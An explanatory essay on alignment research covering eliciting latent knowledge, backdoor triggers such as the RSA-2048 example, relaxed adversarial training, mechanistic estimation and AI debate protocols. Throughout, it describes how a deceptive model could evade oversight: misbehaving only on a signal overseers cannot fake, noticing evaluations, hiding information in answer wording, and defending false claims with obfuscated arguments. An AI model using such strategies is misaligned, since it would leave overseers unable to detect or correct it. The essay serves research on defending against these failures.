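Encrypted messages are a poor source of hard questions. The operator who wrote a message can label it correctly, and the simulator cannot feasibly decrypt it, but the predictor cannot decrypt it either, so the translator has no answer to report and both reporters fail. Encryption would help the builder only if the predictor had broken the code and the reporter lacked the computing power to break it again. The useful questions are therefore ones whose answers the trainers know and the predictor has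 already computed to make its predictions, but which a reporter would need a lot of computation to answer again.

Even with enough hard questions, a mixed reporter that simulates the human on easy questions and translates on hard ones could need less computation than either the translator or the simulator. In the example with one hard question in eleven, the translator and the simulator both average 10¹⁰ steps, while the mixed reporter averages about 1.8 × 10⁹. The mixed reporter could still give a false answer if skilful tampering made a question look easy.

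Christiano and colleagues thought the builder had much more hope of overcoming this counterexample than the earlier ones. They could not rule out a clever set of training questions that would give the translator a large enough advantage, and left this for further research. The contest rules assumed that a human questioner cannot think of questions that force the simulator to do hard reasoning, but the Alignment Research Center admitted that a contestant might find a trick for generating such questions.

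### A penalty on reading late results

The predictor works out the predicted footage last. The simulator needs that footage because it models a person watching it, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out whether a theft takes place. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation behind the results it reads, as well as for its own. If the reporter's own computation weren't penalised, it could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest itself.

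Suppose the predictor works through a scene in 100 stages. At stage 60 a robber takes the diamond from behind a fake screen, and at stage 90 the screen rips in view of the camera. The translator can report the theft after stage 60. The simulator has to keep reading until it can determine whether the footage contains a clue that a person would notice.

In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a reporter can work out what people will believe before it can work out what is true. Suppose a very competent robber, who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft, hacks the camera at stage 20 so that it will show the diamond whatever happens. The theft is still uncertain at that stage, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will believe it is, so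 it answers "safe" forty stages before the translator could report the theft.

Looking for such an argument takes computation, but the search is more worthwhile for a larger predictor because each stage it skips would have taken more steps. Suppose the search takes 10¹⁰ steps and saves forty stages in one case out of twenty, or two stages on average. If a stage takes 10⁹ steps, the search uses five times as many steps as it saves. If a stage takes 10¹² steps, it saves 200 times as many as it uses. The shortcut only has to help on some training questions for training to favour it.

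This bad reporter still contains part of what the builder wants, because it can recognise a diamond that is really there. Christiano and colleagues hoped that people with AI assistance could use imitative generalisation to learn the translator and the shortcuts separately, then discard the shortcuts. They thought it plausible, though less than 50 percent likely, that better penalties would force a typical bad reporter to use direct translation internally.

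Contestants proposed several variations. The Alignment Research Center rejected a limit on the number of the predictor's internal results a reporter may read, because a reporter may need fewer results to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true. Assigning each question a fixed set of results does not work if the predictor keeps a running list of facts, because nobody can tell in advance where on the list a fact will be. Random sets fail if every set that is large enough for the translator is also large enough for the simulator.

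A proposal to compress the predictor's state was harder to defeat. The compressed version has to keep enough information to answer many questions, but not enough to reconstruct the footage. A bad compressor could work out which possible worlds a person would consider likely, then use the shortest code for those worlds. The simplest way to do this is to list every possible world, and ARC was not sure that any feasible method existed in general. ARC accepted the counterexample only by also assuming that some settings allow approximations that need little computation, and it gave the proposal a prize. An unbounded reporter could list every world, so it would not need an approximation.

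### Answers that another AI can use

The largest group of prizewinners would reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, because they describe what the predictor has worked out. A simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to fill in the details that people cannot check. Its answers would then contain information about that state, but decoding it may take a great deal of computation.

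The proposal is therefore most plausible if the second AI has limited computing power. If it had much more, it could decode the scrambled answers, and a dishonest reporter might then earn as much reward as an honest one.

Reporters might also agree on a simpler code with the assistant, for example by hiding information in the wording of their answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered this kind of code almost always available, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that it defeated. Better proposals remove differences in wording and require the answers to be consistent with each other. A dishonest reporter then has to hide its information in the choice of one complete, believable world, which may be infeasible. ARC could imagine cases where this was feasible, but called that a substantive extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that could be defeated only if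 it held.

### Looking consistent

In the proposals so far, the overseers mostly judge a reporter on one scene at a time. They can also compare its answers across scenes. If two scenes are almost identical but people can see the tampering in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a human.

One contestant proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly between similar scenes. In a series of scenes, a robber puts up a fake screen faster and faster, until it goes up between two camera frames. The simulator's answer then suddenly changes from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's stays the same. The Alignment Research Center replied that similar internal states may represent very different scenes. For example, if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes the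 scene it describes. This counterexample doesn't require any advantage in computing power.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical check. Suppose a robber always tries to steal the diamond. Averaged over all plans, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. Some plans include a harmless-looking step, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. The predictor correctly gives plans with this step a 49 percent chance of tampering. People can recognise the step but still think the chance is 1 percent.

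For plans with this step, the predictor predicts footage of a safe diamond about half the time, while people would expect it only 2 percent of the time. When people see such footage, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The simulator combines the predictor's footage with the human explanation, and reports tampering in about 25 percent of scenes and a safe diamond in another 25 percent. It almost never reports both, although they would occur together in about 6 percent of scenes if they were unrelated.

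The translator reports tampering in 49 percent of scenes and a successful defence in 1 percent, and the suspicious pattern does not appear between the two. The overseers can therefore penalise that pattern without understanding how the memory trick works.

A bad reporter can try to pass the check by adjusting its false answers until the pattern disappears. The right adjustment depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. The obvious way to find out is to run the predictor on many scenes, which takes more computation as the predictor grows.

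Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could use a model of intermediate size instead. Suppose the human model has size H, the intermediate model 2H and the predictor 10¹² × H, and that running a model takes computation proportional to its size. Running the intermediate model a million times then takes 2 × 10⁶ × H units of computation. A translator that reads a thousandth of the predictor takes 10⁹ × H, 500 times as much. Cheating therefore takes less computation than translating if the intermediate model is good enough to find the humans' mistakes.

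The cheating reporter may even appear more consistent than the translator. Human beliefs contain systematic errors, so honest answers will not fit them perfectly, but a cheating reporter can adjust its answers to fit. The researchers had very little idea whether this problem ruled out consistency checks altogether.

They called their general argument against such checks "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some check would give the translator a large computational advantage. The Alignment Research Center told contestants that, of the approaches that might surprise it, the most plausible was using the AI itself to help compute the score, for example through consistency checks, so that cheating becomes computationally difficult.

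### Two provers and an unbounded reporter

Christiano and colleagues compare consistency checks to a result in complexity theory about provers who cannot communicate, like the two suspects in separate rooms. A single prover can find the most convincing reply to each question using memory that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size. The verifier therefore cannot use a single prover to check any claim that needs more memory than that.

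Two separated provers have a harder task, because neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. They need a story that holds up for every combination of questions, and in general they cannot find the best such story even in exponential time. The verifier can therefore check many more kinds of claim with two provers than with one. Comparing scenes plays a similar role in the SmartVault game, because the reporter answers about one scene without knowing which others the overseers will compare it with. If scenes can differ in 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 10¹² possible scenes, and checking a false story against all of them could take far more computation than answering honestly.

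The comparison combines two kinds of protection, and extra computing power defeats only one of them. The first is the difficulty of finding the best story, which an unbounded reporter can overcome by checking every scene. Its copies do not have to communicate, because they all run the same program and will each arrive at the same story. The second is found in the protocols with two provers, where a false claim usually fails even if both provers are unbounded, because no story they could agree on would reliably pass the questions.

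This stronger protection requires checks that no false story can pass. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story always passes, because otherwise the checks would establish the truth on their own. People choose between consistent stories partly by preferring simple explanations that have worked before, and that preference is not a consistency check.

A penalty on running time can still work against an unbounded reporter, because training can continue to prefer the faster of two reporters however much computation they could use. The penalty fails when honest reporting becomes slower than deception, or when the overseers stop counting running time. In general, a scheme that protects people only by making deception require more computation gives no protection against a model with unlimited computation. Protection against such a model has to come from information it lacks, or from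 checks that no false answer can satisfy.

### When honesty itself is infeasible

All these penalties assume that training can produce an honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center later considered a predictor that could forecast footage of a safe diamond but have no feasible way to tell whether the diamond is safe or the camera has been hacked. It called the proposals in the original report "complete non-starters" in that case, because no reward for honesty can make a model distinguish the two when doing so is infeasible.

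ARC's closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, you raise a smaller number a to the power n and divide the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, including 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17 and passes for every choice of a. Someone who knew only this test and searched for a large prime with some rare property might find one of these other numbers instead. Factoring it would show that it isn't prime, but could take far too long for a large number.

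Better tests for primes exist, so the difference in this example can feasibly be detected. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) knew of no example where detection is truly infeasible, but still gave only about a 20 percent chance that clearly different mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently, in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* depends on making that distinction, which involves looking inside the predictor for a difference between forecasts where the diamond stays in the vault and forecasts where someone only makes it appear to.

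## What if the model waits for a signal its overseers cannot fake?

The checks described so far test a model's behaviour on inputs the overseers can supply. A model that misbehaves only on an input they cannot supply could pass every check and still misbehave later. Christiano's example is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the public RSA Factoring Challenge. Nobody has yet published the factors.

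The imaginary model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors. The example, which Christiano called silly, shows a weakness in *adversarial training*. In this method, a second AI, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model to behave well on whatever the adversary finds. The adversary may understand the model's rule perfectly and still be unable to factor the number. The developers would then release a model they had never seen misbehave. If somebody later factored the number and the result spread, the model would eventually read it and misbehave.

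Evan Hubinger calls this *conditional defection* in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), written with Christiano's guidance. Hubinger points out that any condition works if checking it is easier than producing an input that meets it.

### Who needs the computing power?

The model has very little to compute. It has to multiply two numbers, compare the product with the 617 digits it has stored, and check that neither number is 1. Each factor should have about 309 digits, so the method taught in schools takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications. A person who did one every two seconds would need about 53 hours, plus time for the additions.

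Limiting the model to polynomial time, or even much more tightly, therefore makes no difference. Suppose that factoring the number takes 10³⁰ steps, the overseers can run 10²⁴ steps, and the model's check takes 10⁵. The overseers can then run 10¹⁹ times as many steps as the model uses, but they would still need a million times more to factor the number, because finding the factors is so much harder than recognising them. Overseers with unbounded computing power would factor the number, show the model the factors during training and penalise what it did.

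In the SmartVault game, by contrast, a limit on the predictor's size could have kept the penalty on running time from failing. A limit that ruled out the RSA-2048 case would have to leave the model unable to multiply long numbers, and therefore useless for a lot of ordinary work. A tighter limit could still reduce the harm the model does after it sees the factors, because causing serious damage takes far more ability than multiplication.

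### More realistic signals

In Hubinger's more ordinary example, a model that learns from a lot of web text could use the date to infer whether it is still in training. Similarly, *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers can easily write "2032" in a test, but they don't know what the news will be that year. If the model requires consistent news that it can confirm from many sources, they lack the information to fake it, so even an overseer with unlimited computing power might fail.

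Some triggers may not exist. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length, and a model could wait for a text that the function SHA-512 turns into 512 zeros. Cryptographers expect such texts to exist, but nobody has proved it. But the overseers can show that the factors of RSA-2048 exist, because quick tests confirm that the number is not prime.

A model without any signal would have to guess when to misbehave. Hubinger considers a model that cannot distinguish training from real use and misbehaves at random, with the probability that gives it the best chance of getting through training and misbehaving afterwards. If training and use last equally long, that chance is at most 25 percent, because the model has a 50 percent chance of getting through training and then a 50 percent chance of misbehaving in use. If use lasts ten times as long, the overall chance rises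 to about 72 percent. A model that waits for the factors is certain to get through training, but it may never receive them.

Ordinary evidence that a situation is real falls between these extremes. A model might look for more detail than a test designer could practically invent, but it would sometimes mistake a test for reality. If it did so once in a million tests, a billion tests would expose it about a thousand times. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses how such mistakes might be used to detect a deceptive model. A deceptive model that makes them will have a higher probability of catastrophic behaviour than a harmless one, even if that probability is too small for testing to reveal. A model that used RSA-2048 as its trigger would practically never make such a mistake, but it would also miss every opportunity that came with weaker evidence.

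### Describing the input instead of producing it

Christiano's own reply was to make the adversary's task easier. In *relaxed adversarial training*, the adversary only has to describe a bad input, which Hubinger calls a *pseudo-input*. The description can be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without anyone having to factor the number. The overseers, helped by AI and by tools that read the model's internal computation, then estimate how likely the model is to misbehave on an input that fits the description. Training penalises the model based on that estimate.

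Some descriptions would be unfair to any model, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Christiano therefore wanted to restrict the descriptions so that a good model could easily behave well on all of them, while an adversary could still easily find one that exposed a bad model. Hubinger instead weights each description by how likely such an input is once the model is in use. The penalty is the largest value, over all descriptions, of

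P(an input fits the description) × P(the model misbehaves, given that it fits).

If the overseers assign a 10 percent chance that the factors appear, and a 90 percent chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.09. A description with a one-in-a-trillion chance of coming true adds almost nothing to the penalty, however badly the model would behave.

The overseers cannot measure the second probability by running the model, because they do not have the input. Hubinger gives a reason to think they could still estimate it. A condition should affect the model's behaviour only if the model knows about it and can test for it. If the overseers work with an enhanced version of the same model, they should know about any such condition too. This assumes that the enhanced version is itself trustworthy, which Hubinger treats as a separate problem.

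The overseers also need to be able to inspect the model's internals. Hubinger wants them to penalize opaque models by default, even if nobody has found a trigger. That makes bad models easier to reject, but some good model must then be transparent enough for the overseers to verify, without being much harder to train or much worse at its work. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and thinks the approach has little chance without it.

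Another version lets the adversary alter the model's internal state. A value somewhere in the network may record whether the factors have appeared. An adversary who finds this value can set it to "yes" and watch what the model does, using only as much computing power as one ordinary run. But the same kind of edit could make a good model look bad. For example, a good model may contain a component that predicts what a hostile opponent would do, and a small change could make the model take those actions itself.

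The breaker can also scramble the rule so that no single value records its result. Telling whether two scrambled programs do the same thing can take an enormous amount of computation. In an extreme case, the model stores its harmful instructions in encrypted form, with the factors as the key. No edit will then reveal the instructions, because the model itself cannot decrypt them until it receives the factors. The overseers could still reject any model containing a block of data they cannot explain. At present this would mean rejecting every large model. Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), calls GPT-5.6 "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic".

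### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Overseers who cannot find the trigger in advance might still notice it when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study how much computing power this takes. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, the trigger. The paper represents models as functions that answer 0 or 1, and defines a game between an attacker and a defender:

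1. The attacker chooses a function from some permitted class, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the first function on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with a 50 percent chance. The defender can inspect the whole function and has to say which case it is.

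The random draw matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger could make the original and altered functions impossible to tell apart. The factors of RSA-2048 are a chosen trigger, so a defence that wins this game might still miss them. If defence fails even in this game, the overseers' prospects against a chosen trigger are even worse.

For a defender with unbounded computing power, success depends on ε and on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's chance of error is roughly the VC dimension times ε. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a billion, that is one in a million, give or take a constant factor.

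The defender does this by relearning the function. It collects the function's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. With the same ε, a sample of 200 million inputs has at most a 20 percent chance of including one where the two functions differ. Most samples therefore contain only answers the original function would give. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and reports a backdoor if most of the predictions disagree with the function's answer.

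Relearning can take exponential time. If an algorithm can learn the class from examples in polynomial time, the defender can run in polynomial time too. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class includes all polynomial-size circuits, which can carry out essentially any feasible computation. The proof relies on two standard cryptographic assumptions. One is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists, meaning that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

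In the proof, the original function uses a secret key to give random-looking answers, and the altered function gives the opposite answer on the trigger only. The attacker scrambles both. Every answer looks random without the key, so a polynomial-time defender cannot tell whether the answer on the trigger is the original or its opposite. An unbounded defender would win almost every time, because the functions differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs. The defence therefore fails even though both sides are limited to polynomial time, as it can with RSA-2048.

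For simpler functions, such as decision trees, the defender can win with almost no computation. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input until it reaches an answer, and it can single out a tiny fraction of inputs only by asking many questions. If inputs are uniformly random, the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 endpoints, and the two trees differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰, then the trigger must pass through at least 30 questions in one of them. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing through that many questions in the original tree, so a path that long almost certainly means that the defender has the altered one. The defender only has to run the tree once and count the questions.

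### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Counting questions means examining how a function reaches its answer, instead of comparing answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to do something similar for neural networks, by calculating from a network's weights how often it will behave catastrophically. In an example from ARC's 2024 post, an action counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If the action is extreme in each respect on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, a simple multiplication gives the probability of catastrophe as 10⁻⁴⁰, whereas no feasible number of tests would reveal such an event.

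ARC also considers a model that misbehaves if its input solves a certain logic puzzle. A random input meets each of the puzzle's conditions with probability 7/8, so multiplying the probabilities for 400 conditions gives an estimate of about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ that it solves the puzzle. If the puzzle was chosen at random, this is the right average over possible puzzles, even though nobody can feasibly find out whether this one has a solution. If training selected a puzzle with many solutions, the estimate may be far too low, and the estimator needs information about how training selected it.

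The factors of RSA-2048 almost never appear among random inputs but may well appear in real use, so an estimate based on random inputs would be near zero and miss the danger. ARC hopes to understand the inputs as well as the model does. If the model has learned that somebody will probably factor RSA-2048, the estimate must include that knowledge.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) made the goal more precise by introducing the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method can use the weights to estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running it on random inputs, with the same amount of computation. For a trained network, the method may also receive an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because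 it is meant for an algorithm.

The estimate has to be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, illustrates this by estimating an average score for the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the scores of 1,000 numbers add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40 divided by 1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate initially assumes that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another, so the other billion numbers still count as zero on average and the estimate is 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. For the same reason, a mechanistic estimate would not treat a million well-behaved test runs as evidence about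 the run in which the factors appear.

By 2026, ARC had a method that beats sampling for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the network's internal values, how they vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve, all without running the network. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a demanding enough standard of accuracy, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

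The experiments used networks 256 units wide. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same amount of computation. With four layers, they had between a hundredth and a tenth of it. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method does especially well on rare events. With a budget equivalent to about 5,700 samples, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30 percent. Sampling on that budget would usually not produce a single such event. In 2024, ARC's methods had not yet beaten the best existing techniques for estimating rare events. The new method outperformed every alternative in the comparison, down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million.

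These guarantees hold only for random weights, and a network with random weights has no hidden rule to find. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, from random to trained networks, to be much harder. One reason is that if an adversary obfuscated a finished network well enough, studying its weights would reveal nothing beyond its answers. ARC therefore plans to follow the network throughout training and add each new piece of structure to the estimator as it appears in the weights.

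In the RSA-2048 case, the estimator would record the rule as training built it into the weights. If the model also learned that people tend to solve famous puzzles eventually, the estimator would record that too. The estimator could then put the chance of catastrophe at roughly the chance that the factors appear, without knowing what they are. The plan would not help with a network that somebody else had trained and scrambled.

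Nobody has done this for an interesting trained network. The *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that explanations of network behaviour very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network below 50 percent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

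### Would training produce such a trigger?

Hubinger writes that it is "a complicated question" why anyone would get such a model, and refers readers to the theory of deceptive alignment. In that theory, a model has its own goals, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training will not change those goals.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a specific rule about RSA-2048. The factors never appear in the training data, so a network scores exactly as well with the rule as without it, and gradient descent neither pushes towards the rule nor removes it. A person could insert the rule deliberately, like the attacker in the backdoor game. Or a model might follow a more general policy of misbehaving only on evidence that its developers could not have produced, and work out for itself what counts as such evidence. That model would need to be able to reason about its own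 situation, but it wouldn't need more computing power than its overseers.

Adversarial training could even encourage such a policy. When the adversary finds an input that causes misbehaviour, training can remove the resulting penalty either by making the model behave better or by making it more careful about when it misbehaves. Christiano describes the same risk in current training, where penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalties. He thinks this failure looks more likely given the evidence of the last few years.

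A model that seeks only reward on its current task would have little use for the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano thinks today's systems have such short-term goals and would try to take over only if this helped with the immediate task. He worries more about a model with ambitious long-term goals. He writes that AI systems already know when developers are evaluating them, so a model that wanted to be widely deployed would look aligned in every evaluation. If training happened to produce such goals, further training would reinforce them. Christiano does not predict that this will happen, but he considers it quite possible that developers will end up with models that seek reward or scheme. He gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

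## Must an honest AI debater match the computing power of a dishonest one?

In debate, training rewards whichever of two AI systems convinces a human judge. If defending a lie is harder than exposing one, the best strategy is to tell the truth, and the judge can be much weaker than either debater.

Complexity theorists model the debaters as two provers, usually named Alice and Bob, and the judge as a weak verifier. Alice proposes an answer and defends it, and Bob looks for flaws. The rules should guarantee that an honest Alice with a correct answer beats any dishonest Bob, and that an honest Bob beats any Alice whose answer is wrong. Under the original rules, the honest debater may need unlimited computing power to win. Later rules let an efficient honest debater beat an unlimited opponent, but only with arguments that are short enough to write out in full or that still hold despite a few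 mistakes.

### Two unbounded debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method and proved the first result about it. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. Suppose that Alice makes one statement x about a question q, Bob makes one reply y, and H then accepts or rejects Alice's case. Alice can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = accept.

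Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can decide every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponential time. With one adviser and no opponent, the same judge could decide only problems whose answers come with a short proof.

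The paper's example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000, and the judge gets the count for the upper half by subtraction. Because her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 20 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

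The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number, but Bob must know in every round which half contains the error. For numbers of up to 300 bits, the debate takes 300 rounds, while the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10⁴⁵ steps. Their theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

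If the debaters have unbounded computing power, the judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to look at. Suppose the answer to a question is the output of a circuit with about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob uses 20 bits to name one gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates.

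For essentially every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge provably needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. Not much improvement on this is possible. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has at most 2ᵏ different places to look, depending on what those bits turn out to be. So if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, k must be at least log₂ n. The result doesn't make the honest debater's task any easier, because the model still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

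### Arguments that neither side can check

Irving and colleagues knew that real debaters would have limits. They hoped that a trained model's compact representation of a problem would let it find the weak point in a huge argument without reading all of it. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument.

A version of their simplest example uses RSA-2048. Both debaters can quickly confirm that it isn't prime, but suppose that Alice claims it is:

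1. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges that seem equally likely to contain it, and claims that neither does.
2. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, and has to guess which range to dispute.
3. Alice divides the disputed range in two again and makes the same kind of claim about each half.

After 20 rounds, Bob has about a one-in-a-million chance of having chosen the half containing the factor every time. Alice needs very little computation, since she only chooses a dividing point in each round. To win reliably, Bob would have to choose the right half every time, and about a thousand right choices in a row would factor the number. He could do that with unlimited computing power but not with only as much as Alice has, even though both of them know that the argument is wrong.

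The judge cannot simply side with the debater who suspects a hidden error. When Alice presents a long and correct proof, a dishonest Bob can also claim that it contains a mistake nobody can find. Whether the proof is flawed or correct, the judge sees one debater who is certain of a step and another who gives it a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA-2048 argument would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments about ranges of factors. They also gave a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. To defend "A", the debater picks another uncertain statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A', then A". If A is true, both hold, and if A is false, exactly one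 fails, depending on B. The debater can split "if A, then F" in a similar way. After 20 rounds the argument has about a million possible endpoints, of which one is false, and the debater does not know which.

They also had people debate physics problems before human judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they had been studying. The honest arguments looked much the same. Two had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. That standard is hard to avoid when an argument depends on every claim. If it needs 100 independent claims and each is 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 37 percent.

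Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions that have a proof short enough for a debater to write out and someone to check. Such debates can still help a person without time to read the proof, but the debaters can no longer use the exponentially large arguments in the 2018 theorem.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted that restriction and showed what is possible within it. The honest debater runs in polynomial time, while the dishonest one may be unbounded. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the simplest version of their protocol:

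1. Alice writes out every step of the argument, including a prediction of what a person would say wherever a step requires human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that is supposedly wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step of her argument must be wrong. Bob can find it by checking the steps one at a time, because each step can be checked without solving the whole problem. With unlimited computing power, Alice can choose the most confusing argument that exists, but she still has to write down the wrong step. If all the steps are correct, Bob has no error to point to, even with unlimited computing power. For an argument of T steps, the honest side needs a number of steps proportional to at most T log T, and the number of questions people must answer doesn't depend on T.

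Human judgements also vary from person to person. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to a group of human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

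When human judgements vary, small errors in many predictions can add up. The theorem therefore depends on a number K, defined so that if no prediction is off by more than one percentage point, the chance of a given final answer is off by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows as K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol would require millions of judgements of a single disputed step, though a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

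The guarantee against an unbounded opponent also relies on human judgement as the standard of truth. If a powerful Alice finds a step that people wrongly approve of, Bob cannot win by pointing to it. The paper leaves open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions.

The main difficulty is the length of the written argument. A model may solve a problem with shortcuts that people cannot follow, and an argument they can follow may be far longer. If the model needs a million steps and the human version needs the cube of that, Alice would have to write 10¹⁸ steps. A million steps is practical but 10¹⁸ is not, even though the increase is only polynomial.

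The 2024 post considers shortening the argument by expanding only the disputed part. Suppose Alice's own reasoning has 1,000 steps and each one expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge, so the full argument has a million steps. If Bob first picks one of Alice's steps and Alice expands only that one, the debaters write 2,000 steps. But this shortcut brings back obfuscated arguments. Alice can fill her 1,000 steps with answers to questions that neither debater can solve, including one wrong answer, and Bob then has to expand them all to be sure of finding the error.

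One remedy in the post is for Bob to test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem the argument depends on. In the factoring case, Bob could multiply two large primes and ask Alice which range contains the smaller one. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If Alice cannot find it, she has no basis for similar claims about RSA-2048. The post gives some examples in which such tests work and others in which they fail.

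### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes". The protocol draws an answer at random using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches.
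2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a fixed number of subclaims, q.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking account of the answers already drawn for the earlier ones. The protocol draws each answer at random using these probabilities.
4. A rule that both sides know combines the drawn answers into a verdict on the original claim. If the verdict differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, Alice gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses and Bob gains.
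5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that one. The stakes rise by a fixed factor in each round.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the drawn answers.

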